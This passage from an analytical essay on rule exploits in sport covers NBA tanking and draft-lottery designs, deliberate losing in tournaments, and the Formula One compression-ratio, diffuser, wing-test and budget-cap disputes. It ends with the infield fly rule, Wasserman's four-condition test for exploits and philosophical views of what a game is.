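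The standings a quarter of the way through the season were less encouraging. Ziller (2026), in *The Zone of Shame consumes all*, counted seven teams on course for 25 wins or fewer, the same number as a year earlier, and five of them were the same teams. This doesn't show that the rules have failed, since a team can try hard and still be terrible. Brooklyn, one of the seven, doesn't control its own pick, so the penalty for finishing in the bottom three can't affect it. Amico (2026), in *Rockets, tied for NBA's best record, have highest odds for No. 1*, reported that the Houston Rockets had the best odds of the first pick despite being tied for the best record in the league. A team with that record gets no lottery balls of its own, so those odds must come from picks it acquired from other teams. Changing the odds doesn't stop a strong team from benefiting from the draft in this way.

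None of this is much evidence yet about tanking, which has typically been worst in the last two months of the season. Even a clear drop by April would be hard to interpret. Some draft analysts consider the 2027 class weak, which reduces the reward for losing under any rules, and several of last season's tanking teams may have been ready to start winning anyway. Comparing teams that own their picks with teams that have traded them away would help, because both groups face the same season but only the first gains from a better pick. The comparison would have to account for teams changing their plans as soon as they heard about the reform. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (Zhou and Guan, 2026) raises this problem for studies of how the new lottery affects the value of picks and players.

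### Why no set of odds solves the problem

In 2021 Martino Banchio and Evan Munro, then graduate students at Stanford, proved that a draft based only on end-of-season records can't both favour the worst teams and remove the reward for losing. If a worse record brings a better chance at a good pick, a team that is out of the playoffs with one game left does better by losing. The only way to prevent this is to give the team the same chance whether it wins or loses, but then the draft no longer favours worse records. Munro told *Scientific American* ("Tanking is ruining NBA basketball. Can math save it?") that "there will always be some tanking" if the NBA uses the draft for competitive balance.

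The more the draft helps weak teams, the more it rewards tanking, and the league can choose the balance. The Wheel, a proposed 30-year rotation in which each team gets each pick once regardless of its record, would remove the reward for losing but give weak teams no help. The 3-2-1 lottery is a compromise that also reduces the worst teams' chances when they aren't tanking. A team that finishes last because it is weak now has a 5.4% chance of the first pick, down from 25% in 1994.

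The proof covers only systems that use final records, so most of the alternatives use something else.

**The Gold plan.** Adam Gold proposed in 2010 that eliminated teams should earn their picks by winning. It works as follows:

1. The league waits until a team can no longer reach the playoffs even if it wins all its remaining games.
2. From then on, it counts the team's wins.
3. The team with the most of these wins gets the first pick.

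Weak teams still get some help under the plan because they are eliminated earlier and have more games left in which to collect wins. *Reducing the Incentive to Tank* (Benesh, 2026) applies the plan to Portland's 2023–24 season, counting a team as eliminated once it can no longer finish sixth, the last place that guarantees a playoff spot. On 11 March 2024 Portland had 18 wins and 46 losses, so it could finish with at most 36 wins. Phoenix already had 38, so Portland was eliminated. It won three more games that season, which would have given it a score of three.

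The Professional Women's Hockey League uses the Gold plan. A team can exploit it by losing on purpose before elimination, so that its wins start counting toward a higher draft pick sooner. The plan may also fail to help the worst teams, which can't win many games however early they start.

**The ex post Gold plan.** Benesh's version keeps the counting of wins but hides the date on which it begins:

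1. When the season ends, the league looks up how many games the sixth-placed team in the conference lost.
2. It finds the date on which each weaker team passed that number of losses.
3. It counts the wins each of those teams had after its own date.

New Orleans finished sixth in 2024 with 33 losses. Portland had 15 wins when it lost for the 34th time on 2 February. It finished with 21, so its score would have been six. Nobody could have known at the time that counting had started on that date. If New Orleans had won its final game in April, Portland's counting would have started on 28 January instead. A loss on 29 January would then have hurt Portland, but with New Orleans's actual record it would have helped.

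The uncertainty deters tanking even when the date is probably still ahead. Suppose a team wins a quarter of the games it tries to win. If the date is still ahead, turning a win into a loss brings it one game closer, which gives the team one more game that counts, worth a quarter of a win on average. If the date has passed, the same loss gives up a whole counted win. The team should therefore tank only if it is more than 80% sure that the date is still ahead.

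Since 2000 the sixth-placed team has lost between 28 and 41 games, so early in the season a team with ten losses knows that its date is far off and still gains a little from losing. The plan also helps improving teams more than weak ones. Benesh's retrospective rankings put Houston, which won 41 games in 2023–24, second for the draft and Detroit, which won 14, fourth. Teams would have played differently under the plan, so the exact ranking means little, but a strong finish would always help a team's draft position a lot.

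**Banchio and Munro's mechanism.** Their own proposal rewards losses only while teams still have a good reason to win:

1. Early in the season, poor results improve a team's position in the draft.
2. The league keeps estimating how much each team still has to gain from trying to reach the playoffs.
3. It stops counting losses before a team would prefer losing to winning.

The draft then favours teams that were bad while they were trying to win. In theory this meets both aims. Highley, Duncan and Volkov (2026), in *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation*, object that the league would need to know how much each team privately values a pick, and that fans couldn't follow the calculation. Some teams also have so little hope that they would prefer to lose from the first day, so the league would have no results from when they were trying. A fixed date is simpler, and the NBA considered locking the lottery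 order on 1 March. But if teams know the date in advance, they can lose on purpose before it, and Munro says league officials worried about this.

Highley and colleagues propose a draft lottery in which unused tickets carry over from year to year. Every team that misses the playoffs would receive 1,000 tickets, regardless of its record. A team would lose all its tickets if it won the first pick or the championship, and a quarter, half or three-quarters of them for lesser successes. A team that missed the playoffs for four years without winning anything in the lottery would have four times as many tickets as one that had just dropped out of the playoffs with none saved. The system would help the weakest teams over several years, but losing more games after elimination would earn a team no extra tickets.

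The plan by Highley and colleagues depends on teams preferring the playoffs to the lottery, but it could make that choice harder for a team with a long record of failure. A team with 5,000 of 35,000 tickets gives up a 14% chance of the first pick that year if it narrowly makes the playoffs, although it keeps the tickets if it loses in the first round. Highley and colleagues recognise that teams might also prefer the lottery when the draft class is exceptional. They propose surveying journalists about each class and letting some playoff teams into the lottery in exceptional years.

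### When a tournament rewards losing

A badly designed tournament can reward losing even without a draft. At the 2012 Olympics, women's doubles badminton began with groups of four pairs, and the top two in each group advanced to the quarter-finals. Kendall and Lenten write that before the last match in Group A, a Chinese pair and a South Korean pair had each beaten the other two pairs, so both had already qualified and were playing only for first place. Winning the group should have brought an easier quarter-final.

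But everybody already knew that another Chinese pair had unexpectedly finished second in Group D. The winner of Group A would be in the same half of the draw as that pair, while the runner-up could not meet them before the final. Both pairs in Group A apparently tried to lose. A second South Korean pair then tried to lose its own last match, against an Indonesian pair, to upset the plan. The organisers disqualified all four pairs for offences that included "not using one's best efforts to win a match".

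Unlike Somerset's cricketers in 1979, the players had broken a written rule, but the format had given them a reason to do so. Playing the last group matches at the same time, a common precaution in other tournaments, would not have removed that reason, because the Group D result was already settled. Kendall and Lenten suggest drawing the quarter-finals only after all the group matches, so that players cannot know in advance which opponents they would avoid by losing.

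Punishing a team afterwards also requires proof that it wasn't trying. At the 2014 basketball World Cup, Australia led Angola by 13 points at half-time, rested key players near the end and lost. The defeat meant Australia couldn't meet the United States before the semi-finals. Turkey knocked Australia out by one point in the next round, and an investigation later cleared Australia of tanking.

Organisers can look for such situations before a tournament begins. A format is incentive compatible if no team can gain by losing. Csató measured how often a format fails this test, which researchers had usually treated as a yes-or-no question, using Europe's qualifying competition for the 2022 football World Cup. The top two teams in each of ten groups either qualified or went into the play-offs. Two more play-off places went to the best-ranked group winners from an earlier competition, the Nations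 League, that had not finished in the top two of their qualifying groups. A low-ranked Nations League group winner therefore gained when a higher-ranked one finished in the top two. Albania, for example, could have improved its chances by losing twice to Hungary.

Csató simulated the draw and every match ten million times, using ratings of the teams' strength. In each simulation, he looked for a Nations League winner that had just missed a play-off place. He then gave a higher-ranked rival in its group 100 extra goals in each of their two matches, which amounts to a deliberate defeat, and checked whether the losing team would now get a place. This happened in about 1.4% of the simulations. The risk was concentrated in a few pairs of teams. Slovenia and Hungary had roughly a 10% chance of being in the same group, and if they were, there was about an 8% chance that Slovenia could gain by losing.

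His solution was to keep 14 such pairs of teams out of the same group, as organisers already did with some countries for political reasons. This cut the figure to below 0.013% without changing the rest of the format. The simulation counts cases in which losing would have helped in hindsight, but it can't show whether a team would have recognised the chance in time or been willing to take it.

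## Formula One: when the test is narrower than the rule

Tournament organisers can simulate a format before anyone plays in it. The FIA has a harder job in Formula One because it must write limits for parts that nobody has designed yet, then find a way to measure whatever the teams build. Its tests reproduce only some of the conditions a car meets on the track. Teams know the tests and design parts to pass them.

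### How the FIA checks a car

The FIA's *Section C* (2026), which contains the technical regulations, has more than 250 pages of limits on things such as a car's dimensions, mass and materials. A car must comply with all of them "at all times during a Competition", and the team must prove that it does to the FIA and the stewards, the officials who judge disputes at each race. Inspectors also check many of the limits with physical tests, such as hanging weights on the bodywork and scanning the car to compare it with the team's computer model.

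A team that is unsure about a new design may ask the FIA's technical department for an opinion. The team has to describe the design in full and explain how it will make the car faster and what it might lead to in the long term. The FIA can also issue a technical directive, a notice to all teams about how it will interpret or check a regulation. A directive needs no vote, so it is much quicker than a rule change, but it can't alter the text of the rule.

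Teams can also protest a rival's car to the stewards and appeal if they lose. The FIA's Court of Appeal held in 2009 that the technical department's opinions are only advisory, and that the stewards, and ultimately the court, make binding interpretations. F1Technical's *Full diffuser decision of the FIA Court of Appeal* (2009) reproduces the judgment.

Manufacturers must also approve any substantive change to the engine rules before it goes to the World Motor Sport Council. There were five manufacturers in 2026, and GPFans reports that a 4–1 majority was enough for the change they voted on that February.

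### Sixteen to one

That vote concerned the compression ratio, which measures how tightly an engine squeezes its fuel and air before they ignite. As a piston moves up and down, it passes through the swept volume of its cylinder. The space left above it at the top of its stroke is the clearance volume. The ratio is

(swept volume + clearance volume) / clearance volume

A 2026 engine has six equal cylinders and a total capacity of 1,600 cubic centimetres, so each piston sweeps 266.7 cubic centimetres. At a compression ratio of *r*, the clearance volume, which is the space left above the piston at the top of its stroke, is 266.7/(*r* − 1). That gives 17.8 cubic centimetres at 16:1, the new limit, and 15.7 at 18:1, the limit until 2025. The difference is less than half a teaspoon, and because the cylinder is 80 millimetres wide, a piston that stopped 0.42 millimetres closer to the top would make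 it up.

A higher compression ratio gets more work out of the same fuel, which matters because the rules cap the fuel's energy at 3,000 megajoules an hour, or 833 kilowatts. An engine that turned 48% of this into work would produce 400 kilowatts, about 540 horsepower. The textbook formula for the efficiency of an ideal petrol engine is 1 − 1/*r*^0.35, where *r* is the compression ratio and the exponent suits hot fuel and air. The last column of the table applies this formula to a 540-horsepower engine.

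| Compression ratio | Clearance volume (cubic cm) | Piston closer to the top by | Extra power, ideal engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0 | 17.8 | – | – |
| 16.3 | 17.4 | 0.07 mm | 2 hp |
| 17.0 | 16.7 | 0.22 mm | 7 hp |
| 18.0 | 15.7 | 0.42 mm | 13 hp |

Metal parts expand by tenths of a millimetre as an engine warms up, so the temperature at which inspectors measure the compression ratio affects the result. The FIA's *Section C* (2025), published the October before the season, limited the ratio to 16.0 and required the measurement to be "executed at ambient temperature", with the engine cold.

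Heat normally lowers the compression ratio. The rules require at least 168 millimetres between the centre of the crankshaft and the top of the engine block. If the block is aluminium, warming it from 20°C to 130°C lengthens that distance by about 0.42 millimetres. Steel parts inside the block with the same total length grow by only 0.22 millimetres, so the piston ends up 0.2 millimetres further from the top. On these rough figures, an engine with a ratio of 16.0 when cold has a ratio of about 15.2 when hot. A manufacturer that could keep the ratio from falling would have an advantage over its rivals, even if the ratio never exceeded 16.0. A manufacturer that could make the ratio rise would have a larger advantage.

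### The claims about Mercedes

In December 2025 reports spread that Mercedes and Red Bull had each found a way to make the compression ratio rise. GPblog's *Why the FIA has itself to blame for the 2026 engine loophole* traced the problem to the FIA's own drafting. The previous rule was a single sentence that banned ratios above 18.0 and didn't mention temperature. When the FIA lowered the limit, it added a passage specifying that the ratio would be measured at ambient temperature.

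GPblog is right that the added words helped whoever was using the trick. Under the old wording, a team would have struggled to argue that the ratio of a hot engine didn't count. But inspectors would not have caught anybody with the old wording alone, because they would still have had to measure the engine at some temperature, and a cold engine is the easiest to measure.

By the start of the season, the dispute was mainly about Mercedes. In *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward*, Noble writes that its rivals couldn't work out how it had designed internal parts that raised the compression ratio when hot. Motorsport.com's *F1 compression ratio saga* reports that some of them suspected a pre-chamber in the cylinder. Mercedes replied that its engine was fully legal, and every engine the FIA checked at the first race, in Australia, complied with the rules.

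The text gave Mercedes a good case. Although a car must comply at all times, which appears to cover a hot engine on the track, the April 2026 edition of the regulations says the numbers in the engine chapter are static values at ambient temperature unless the rules state otherwise. On that reading, an engine that measured 16.0 cold still complied while it ran at 17 or 18. The rivals had a better argument from the purpose of the limit. The FIA described the compression ratio as one of the key targets of the new rules, meant to attract new manufacturers, and a newcomer gains little from an easy limit if an experienced rival can run above it.

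The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Noble reports that rivals put it at up to 13 horsepower, worth 0.3 to 0.4 seconds a lap, while the Mercedes team boss, Toto Wolff, put it at a couple of horsepower at best. Over a 60-lap race, the rivals' figure is worth 18 to 24 seconds and Wolff's about three. By the ideal formula, 13 horsepower requires a ratio of 18, which was the old limit, while Wolff's figure requires only 16.3. Real engines lose some of the theoretical gain as heat, so the rivals' figure looks like an upper bound. However, if rivals' engines dropped to about 15.2 when hot, the gap between them and Mercedes would have been wider than a comparison with 16.0 suggests.

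### The hot test

The FIA and the manufacturers spent weeks developing a way to measure how the compression ratio changes with heat. The FIA then proposed to the manufacturers that, from 1 August 2026, engines would have to meet the limit both at ambient temperature and at 130°C. GrandPrix247's *FIA announces changes in Formula 1 engine compression measurement from July 2026* points out that more than half of the 24-race season would have been over by then.

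After further talks the manufacturers unanimously agreed to a different timetable, which the FIA announced on 28 February:

| Period | Temperature at which the ratio must not exceed 16.0 |
|---|---|
| Until 31 May 2026 | Ambient |
| 1 June to 31 December 2026 | Ambient and 130°C |
| From 2027 | 130°C only |

The calendar then had seven races before 1 June, according to AP's *There's been a change to F1's engine rules* (2026).

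Noble explains that dropping the cold test in 2027 was the part of the rule change that Mercedes's rivals needed most. A conventional engine has its highest ratio when cold, so as long as the cold test exists, its designers have to start at 16.0 and accept whatever they lose with heat. With only a hot test, they can start higher. On the rough figures above, an engine could measure 16.9 cold and still pass at 130°C. Without any special mechanism, its ratio on the track would rise from 15.2 to 16.0, worth about six horsepower in the ideal formula.

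Mercedes voted for the change and expected to pass the new test without difficulty. Its vote is weak evidence that the test would not put it at a disadvantage, because the other four manufacturers could have outvoted it.

Even a test at 130°C doesn't reproduce the conditions in an engine at racing speed, where the top of the piston is far hotter than the block and the moving parts stretch under load. From 1 June the FIA therefore also banned any component or arrangement that is "designed or functions to increase the compression ratio in operating conditions beyond 16 ...". The ban covers those conditions, but it is harder to enforce because inspectors would have to find the mechanism.

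Small measurement errors also matter, because an error of a tenth of a cubic centimetre in the clearance volume changes the ratio by almost 0.1. Numerical limits in the regulations are exact however many decimals they have, so a team can't round 16.04 down to 16.0. Each manufacturer writes the procedure for measuring its own engine, under FIA guidance and subject to FIA approval, so the FIA has to make sure that the five procedures are equally strict.

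### Results after June

The hot test first applied at the Monaco Grand Prix (Larkam, *Mercedes F1 engine loophole trick banned at Monaco GP*, 2026). Mercedes struggled to match Ferrari in Friday practice there, according to Crash.net's *Ferrari "clearly the team to beat"* (2026).

Monaco is a poor place to look for a loss of engine power, because the track is so slow and twisting that power matters less there than almost anywhere else. The cars had also changed in other ways. *McLaren leads F1 development charge for Monaco GP with host of upgrades* (2026) covers the new parts that teams brought to the race, and *Revealed* (2026) describes the small extra wings that teams added to take advantage of a separate rule change that weekend.

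A few days later Mercedes got permission to improve its engine. Manufacturers can't freely redesign an engine once the FIA has approved its specification, but a scheme called Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities allows upgrades for those that have fallen behind. After the first five rounds the FIA judged Red Bull's engine the best and allowed Ferrari and Mercedes to upgrade theirs, according to *Mercedes, Ferrari poised for surprise F1 engine free-kick* (Waterworth, 2026). The headline of *'Baffling' F1 ADUO verdict questioned after Mercedes granted engine upgrade* (2026) suggests the decision caused some confusion.

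The FIA's ranking is some evidence against the largest claims about Mercedes, since it covers races run before the hot test, when any advantage from the trick should have been greatest. But Mercedes could have gained from a higher compression ratio and still been behind for other reasons. Red Bull was also under suspicion in December, so its first place in the ranking doesn't show that compression was unimportant.

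The argument resumed that autumn when Kimi Antonelli won the drivers' championship for Mercedes. The Dutch site Autoblog suggested that Mercedes had been less dominant after the June change and that Antonelli had built his lead while the old test was in force. The Judge (2026) replied in *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* that tracks, upgrades, reliability, tyres, weather and strategy also affect results, and that no official had found Mercedes in breach of the rules.

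Comparing teams would be more informative than comparing Mercedes's own results before and after June. Mercedes also supplies engines to McLaren, Alpine and Williams, so if the hot test reduced the engine's power, all four teams should have lost speed on the straights relative to the rest of the field. A problem with Mercedes's own car would affect only Mercedes. Kennedy-Shaffer used this method, called difference-in-differences, for left-handed batters. It would work less well here because the permission to upgrade came within days of the new test, and extra power from an upgrade could hide a loss from the test. There would also be no loss to detect if Mercedes was right that its engine would pass unchanged.

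### Diffusers and flexible wings

The double diffuser of 2009 exploited a gap in the wording of the height limit itself. A diffuser is the part of a car's floor that controls the air flowing out from underneath. It lowers the pressure under the car, which presses the car onto the track and lets it corner faster. The 2009 rules were meant partly to reduce the disturbed air behind each car so that others could follow closely and overtake. In one area at the back, bodywork "visible from beneath the car" could be no more than 175 millimetres above the lowest level of the floor.

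Brawn, Toyota and Williams built a second diffuser above the first. The floor had two levels joined by vertical walls, and the teams shaped the levels so they could leave gaps between the walls. Air passed through the gaps to the upper diffuser. The height limit did not apply to that diffuser because it was not visible from directly below.

Ferrari, Renault and Red Bull lost their protest at the first race and then their appeal, in which the FIA defended the three teams they had protested against. The Court of Appeal held that it could use a rule's purpose to interpret an ambiguous text, but not to override a clear one. It also noted that nobody had produced conclusive evidence that the double diffuser made following another car harder. The protesters argued that every team would now have to spend money copying the design, but the court called that irrelevant to the design's legality. Ferrari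 did have to redesign its car, according to RNZ's *Brawn relief at FIA diffuser ruling* (2009).

The rule on flexible wings sets a clear limit, but inspectors can't check it directly. A wing presses the car down in corners but slows it on the straights, so teams want one that bends out of the way at high speed. The rules require rigid bodywork, but nothing is perfectly rigid, so the FIA applies a load to the stationary car and limits how far the wing may move. Starting with the Spanish Grand Prix in June 2025, it cut the permitted movement in the main front-wing test from 15 to 10 millimetres. Some rivals had expected the change to hurt McLaren, but McLaren finished first and second in that race.

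The air on the track loads a wing differently from a test weight in the garage. In the main test for the redesigned 2026 cars, inspectors press down on each side of the front wing with 1,000 newtons, about the weight of a 100-kilogram mass. Each side may move by up to 15 millimetres. A team could try to build a wing that stayed stiff up to 1,000 newtons and bent easily beyond that. The 2026 rules forbid this by requiring the wing to bend in proportion to the load, up to the greatest load it carries on the track. A wing that moves 15 millimetres under 1,000 newtons should move about 30 under 2,000.

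The rules also ban any system that circumvents the tests, or that the FIA suspects of doing so. The FIA may add tests if it suspects that a part is moving, and it can require teams to put contrasting markers on the bodywork and carry extra cameras. The cameras show the wing under real air loads, which is much closer to what the FIA cares about. The footage gives the FIA good grounds for a new test, but the load test is easier to apply consistently because inspectors can compare a number with a limit.

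*Mercedes forced to alter controversial diffuser after rival F1 team scrutiny* (Larkam and Cooper, 2026) reports that Mercedes had to change its diffuser in late June 2026, a few weeks after the hot test began, because rivals had questioned the design. This change came during the season, whereas in 2009 the protesters lost and the diffusers stayed. The new diffuser is another reason to be careful when interpreting Mercedes's results after June.

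### Staff outside the budget cap

The FIA faces a similar gap when it checks spending. A budget cap limits what each team may spend on racing in a year, and the FIA enforces it by examining accounts. Accounts record who was paid for which job, but two engineers can share a useful idea without the exchange appearing in the accounts.

Most of the top teams belong to organisations that also work on other technology, such as yachts and bicycles. For years rivals suspected that engineers in those departments, whose pay was outside the cap, were helping with the racing car. Nobody proved it. Noble (2026), in *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation*, describes three repairs, each stricter than the last:

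- In 2023 a technical directive, TD45, made teams count the full value of any intellectual property that such a department passed to the racing team.
- Some teams then counted only part of the salary of people who split their time between racing and other projects. The FIA responded by counting the whole salary of anyone who contributed anything to the racing team.
- In October 2026 the World Motor Sport Council approved 12 pages of new rules for 2027 that physically separate the two groups.

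Racing staff and other staff will no longer be allowed to share an office. Electronic locks must control access to their areas, and teams must keep the access records for three years. Both groups may use a wind tunnel or a simulator, but not at the same time. They may eat in the same canteen as long as nobody does their main work there. Their computer systems must be separate. The racing team may pass a limited amount of knowledge to the other departments, but those departments may not pass any to the racing team.

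Someone who moves to the racing team must first spend three months doing no work for either side, then work only on racing for a year. If someone leaves the racing team for the other side, they still count towards that year's cap. Coop (2026), in *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole*, says the aim is to stop people who officially belong to another department from working on the Formula One project.

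The FIA has in effect stopped trying to measure help and now restricts the opportunities to give it. Inspectors can check a door record far more easily than they can work out what a remark over lunch was worth. The burden falls on every team with such a department, including any that had never broken the cap, and Noble reports that several teams resisted. Colleagues can still talk in the car park, so the rules reduce the opportunities without removing them.

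### When should a repair take effect?

A team that has built a part to pass the published test can reasonably object if the test then changes. Mercedes had especially strong grounds to object. The FIA had to approve each manufacturer's measuring procedure. Manufacturers also had to submit their final engine specifications by 1 March, according to PlanetF1's *FIA closes compression ratio loophole with F1 2026 rule change*, and the FIA announced the new test the day before, which would have left Mercedes one day to design a different engine if it had needed one.

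But the same deadline is the best argument for acting quickly. In 2009, teams without a double diffuser could pay to develop one during the season. In 2026, Mercedes's rivals could not freely redesign their engines, so any advantage from compression might have lasted all year. They too had spent years designing engines for the published rules, and had assumed that the 16:1 limit would apply while the car was on the track as well as when it was tested in the garage.

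Asking the FIA about a design before racing it gives a team only limited protection. F1Technical's *Toyota reacts on diffuser approval* reports that Toyota used the consultation procedure before racing its 2009 diffuser. The court upheld the design, but Renault, which opposed it, told the court that the FIA's technical department had earlier rejected similar ideas from Renault. The FIA disputed that the ideas were the same, and the court held that the department's opinions could not settle the matter anyway. A team can therefore drop an idea after an unfavourable opinion, only for a rival to win with a similar one.

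The regulations have a default rule for technology they don't specifically cover. If the FIA considers it permissible, a team may use it until the end of the championship in which it first appears. The Formula One Commission then reviews it, and the FIA may ban it if the Commission thinks it adds nothing to the sport. This protects the team's investment for one season, but the team can't count on a second. The double diffuser lasted longer because it wasn't banned until 2011.

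Letting every exploit last the season rewards secrecy. The FIA can ban a design before the first race if a team reveals it in the autumn, so a team gains a full year's use by hiding it until the cars are on the track. The FIA could reduce this incentive by promising a season's use only to teams that had fully disclosed the design beforehand, and reserving the right to act sooner against the rest. But teams would have to trust the FIA to keep their secrets, and the FIA might not be able to spot the consequences of a design from drawings.

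The compression-ratio compromise is defensible on these grounds. Mercedes kept the results it had earned under the old test and had three months' notice of the new one, and its rivals did not have to wait until August. But three months is very little time to redesign an engine, and if Mercedes had failed the hot test, the FIA would have had to choose between allowing an emergency redesign and excluding four teams' cars, a third of the grid, from the races that followed.

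## Noticing an exploit and deciding whether it is one

Rivals are often the first to notice an exploit, because they study the opponents who beat them. Formula One teams, for example, suspected a Mercedes engine that had passed the FIA's checks. Rivals are especially useful when the exploit is inside one team's equipment, where it doesn't show up in the league's statistics.

Rivals complain about what hurts them, which may not hurt the sport. A team has a reason to keep quiet about an idea it hopes to copy, and a strong basketball team has a reason to keep quiet about opponents who are tanking, because they give it easy wins. Teams that do complain tend to exaggerate. Mercedes's rivals, for example, claimed a far larger gain in power than Mercedes admitted. A governing body can use rivals' complaints to decide what to investigate, but it has to measure the harm itself.

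When every team uses an exploit, nobody is left to complain, but league statistics can still reveal it. Those statistics depend on how someone defines the event being counted. In the tush push, an American football play, the quarterback takes the ball and drives into the defenders while teammates shove him from behind. The Philadelphia Eagles used it 27 times in the 2025 season according to Reiss and Seifert (2026), in *Rich McKay*, but 33 times according to a tracking website quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The NFL might have given up trying to ban the Tush Push* (2026). Statistics also can't reveal an exploit that happens only once, like the underarm ball of 1981.

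For rare events, a league needs people who watch the games and think about what a tactic could lead to. In American football, the National Football League (NFL) gives this job to a Competition Committee of coaches, owners and team executives. In *Football and the Infield Fly Rule*, the law professor Howard Wasserman notes that a single play is often enough to prompt a new rule, and that the committee is most likely to respond to plays in the Super Bowl, the championship game. The committee may therefore take longer to consider a problem that arises in a minor game.

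Referees and inspectors attend every game or race, but they look for breaches of the rules, and an exploit may not breach any. Inspectors measure only what their procedure requires. Referees do notice when a tactic makes the game harder to judge. In September 2025, officials missed a false start when an Eagles blocker moved before the play began on a tush push against Kansas City. A training video described on the NFL's website acknowledged the mistake and called the play very hard to officiate. The league then told officials to "call these plays tight", according to Front Office Sports (2026).

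Surveys and audience figures come closest to measuring whether a tactic has spoiled the game, but they do little to identify the cause. Before its 2023 rule changes, MLB said its research showed that fans wanted faster games with more action. A fan can find a game dull without knowing whether to blame strikeouts, fielding positions or slow pitchers. Audience figures are even harder to interpret because they also depend on which teams are winning and which stars are fit.

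### The infield fly

Once a governing body has noticed a strategy, it has to decide whether the strategy is an exploit or just good play. Wasserman (2013), in *The Economics of the Infield Fly Rule*, proposes a test with four conditions:

- Players deliberately fail to do what the game ordinarily expects of them.
- They gain far more than they give up, at their opponents' expense.
- Once the play has begun, the opponents have no effective answer.
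- The advantage is large enough that players have a reason to repeat the tactic whenever the situation arises.

Wasserman argues that if all four hold, rule-makers are justified in writing a special rule that imposes the result the play would normally have had. Otherwise, they should leave the situation to the ordinary rules.

His model is baseball's infield fly rule, which covers high, soft hits that an infielder can easily catch. Without the rule, such a hit would trap a batting team with runners on first and second base and fewer than two outs. If a fielder catches the ball in the air, the defence can put out any runner who has strayed too far from their original base. If the ball lands, the batter runs to first base, so both runners must move up, and the defence can put them out by getting the ball to the next bases before they arrive.

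| | Fielder catches the ball | Fielder lets it drop |
|---|---|---|
| Runners stay near their bases | One out | Two outs |
| Runners set off early | Two outs or more | Usually one out at most |

The ball hangs in the air long enough for the fielder to see what the runners are doing before he decides. He lets it drop if they stay and catches it if they run, so he can expect two outs either way. If both sides had to choose at the same moment, the runners could sometimes guess right. SABR's *Revisiting the Origin of the Infield Fly Rule* contrasts this play with an ordinary ground ball, on which a runner at first base will probably be out but still has a correct choice, to run hard for second.

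The extra out is valuable. With one out, catching the ball leaves runners on first and second with two outs, and a major-league team in that position scores roughly 0.4 runs on average in the rest of the inning. Letting the ball drop and turning a double play ends the inning. With nobody out, the batting team can expect about 0.9 runs after a catch and about 0.2 after a double play. The fielder risks only a bad bounce or a poor throw.

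The infield fly rule removes the trap by having the umpire call the batter out while the ball is still in the air. The runners no longer have to make room for him, so they can stay where they are. The defence gets the one out it would have got from a catch and has nothing to gain by letting the ball fall.

A milder trick prompted the rule. In 1893 John Montgomery Ward of the New York Giants let an easy pop-up drop with one out and a runner only on first base. He then put out the fast runner at second while the slow batter reached first, so the defence still got just one out. Baseball banned the trick that winter, but in 1895 it narrowed the rule to situations with at least two runners on base, where a double play was likely. A fielder may again do what Ward did, as long as he lets the ball fall untouched. This fits Wasserman's test, since swapping one runner for another is a much smaller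 gain than an extra out.

Wasserman finds one other baseball play that meets all four conditions. Until the 1880s, a catcher with the bases loaded could deliberately drop the third strike, step on home plate and throw to another base for a double play. Baseball ended this play too, by making the batter out on strikes even if the catcher drops the ball. The two cases support the claim that the test describes how baseball's rule-makers have behaved, although Wasserman built the test with one of them in mind.

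The infield fly rule still has opponents, and *Time to Drop the Infield Fly Rule* (2015) calls for abolishing it. Critics point out that many other lopsided plays have no special rule. Wasserman answers that on those plays the disadvantaged side can usually respond, or gets something in return. A more practical objection is that umpires must judge whether an infielder could catch the ball with "ordinary effort". In a 2012 playoff game in Atlanta, an umpire called an infield fly on a ball that came down in left field. The runners had enough time to advance safely when it dropped, so the defence could not have made the double play that the rule exists to prevent. Fans threw debris onto the field and delayed the game for ten minutes.

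### Twelve defenders

The test also works for a more recent tactic in American football. In the Super Bowl of February 2012, the New York Giants led the New England Patriots by four points with 17 seconds left, and the Patriots were 56 yards from the touchdown they needed. The Giants defended the next play with 12 players, one more than the rules allow, and the Patriots' pass was incomplete. The penalty moved the Patriots five yards closer, but the play had used eight seconds. They had time for only one more attempt, and it failed.

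Wasserman saw no sign that the Giants had done this on purpose, but a former NFL defensive coach had designed a play for exactly this situation, with as many as three extra defenders. That play meets all four conditions. The team would be seeking a penalty, which players are supposed to avoid. It would give up five yards that hardly matter and use up almost half of the remaining time. The offense could only run its play against the extra defenders, and any team in the same position would have a reason to copy the tactic.

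Since the 2012 season, officials have stopped the play before it starts if a defence lines up with too many players, so no time runs off the clock. The NFL acted on a tactic that perhaps nobody had yet used deliberately in a big game. It had little reason to wait for clear proof of intent, because a sensible coach who did the arithmetic would use the tactic.

The test is stricter than most leagues' practice. MLB restricted the infield shift, for example, even though batters could have answered it by bunting. Wasserman allows for this by distinguishing special rules for one situation from general adjustments to the balance of a sport. MLB made a general adjustment after pitchers dominated the 1968 season, lowering the pitcher's mound from 15 inches to 10 without having to show that batters were helpless. A league has a strong reason to act when a strategy meets the test, but it can also have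 good reasons to change a rule when the strategy doesn't.

### Three views of what a game is

Wasserman's first condition depends on what players are expected to do in a game. Philosophers of sport disagree about where those expectations come from, and so about whether a legal strategy can be wrong.

Formalists hold that a game consists only of its written rules. In the classic account, *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits argued that playing a game means pursuing a goal using only the means the rules allow, although more efficient means exist. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole by hand would not be playing golf. On this view, a cheat isn't really playing, but someone who finds an unexpected method within the rules is, so a formalist would let the underarm ball of 1981 stand.

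The strongest argument for formalism is about fairness. Both teams agreed to the same written rules and could read them beforehand, but neither could know what unwritten purpose an official might later find in them. A formalist may still dislike a rule and want it changed for next season, but thinks it is wrong to punish a team for using the rule while it was in force, as English cricket's governing body did when it expelled Somerset in 1979.

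Fred D'Agostino argued in *The Ethos of Games* (1981) that nobody plays by the written rules alone. Basketball's rules forbid a lot of contact that players and referees accept, and the game would be unplayable if referees penalised all of it. D'Agostino called these shared conventions the ethos of a game and considered them as much a part of it as the rules. A conventionalist would judge a lawful exploit by whether players treat it as acceptable. By that test, walking a dangerous baseball hitter on purpose is legitimate because players now expect it, but the underarm ball is not, since even Australia's wicketkeeper disapproved.

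This explains how people can recognise a breach of the spirit of the game without being able to point to a rule. It is less helpful with a new strategy, for which no convention exists yet. Players used to the old way of playing will often dislike the new one, and counting their dislike as a convention would make almost any innovation wrong. Conventions can also be unfair, and players' acceptance of an unfair convention does little to justify it.

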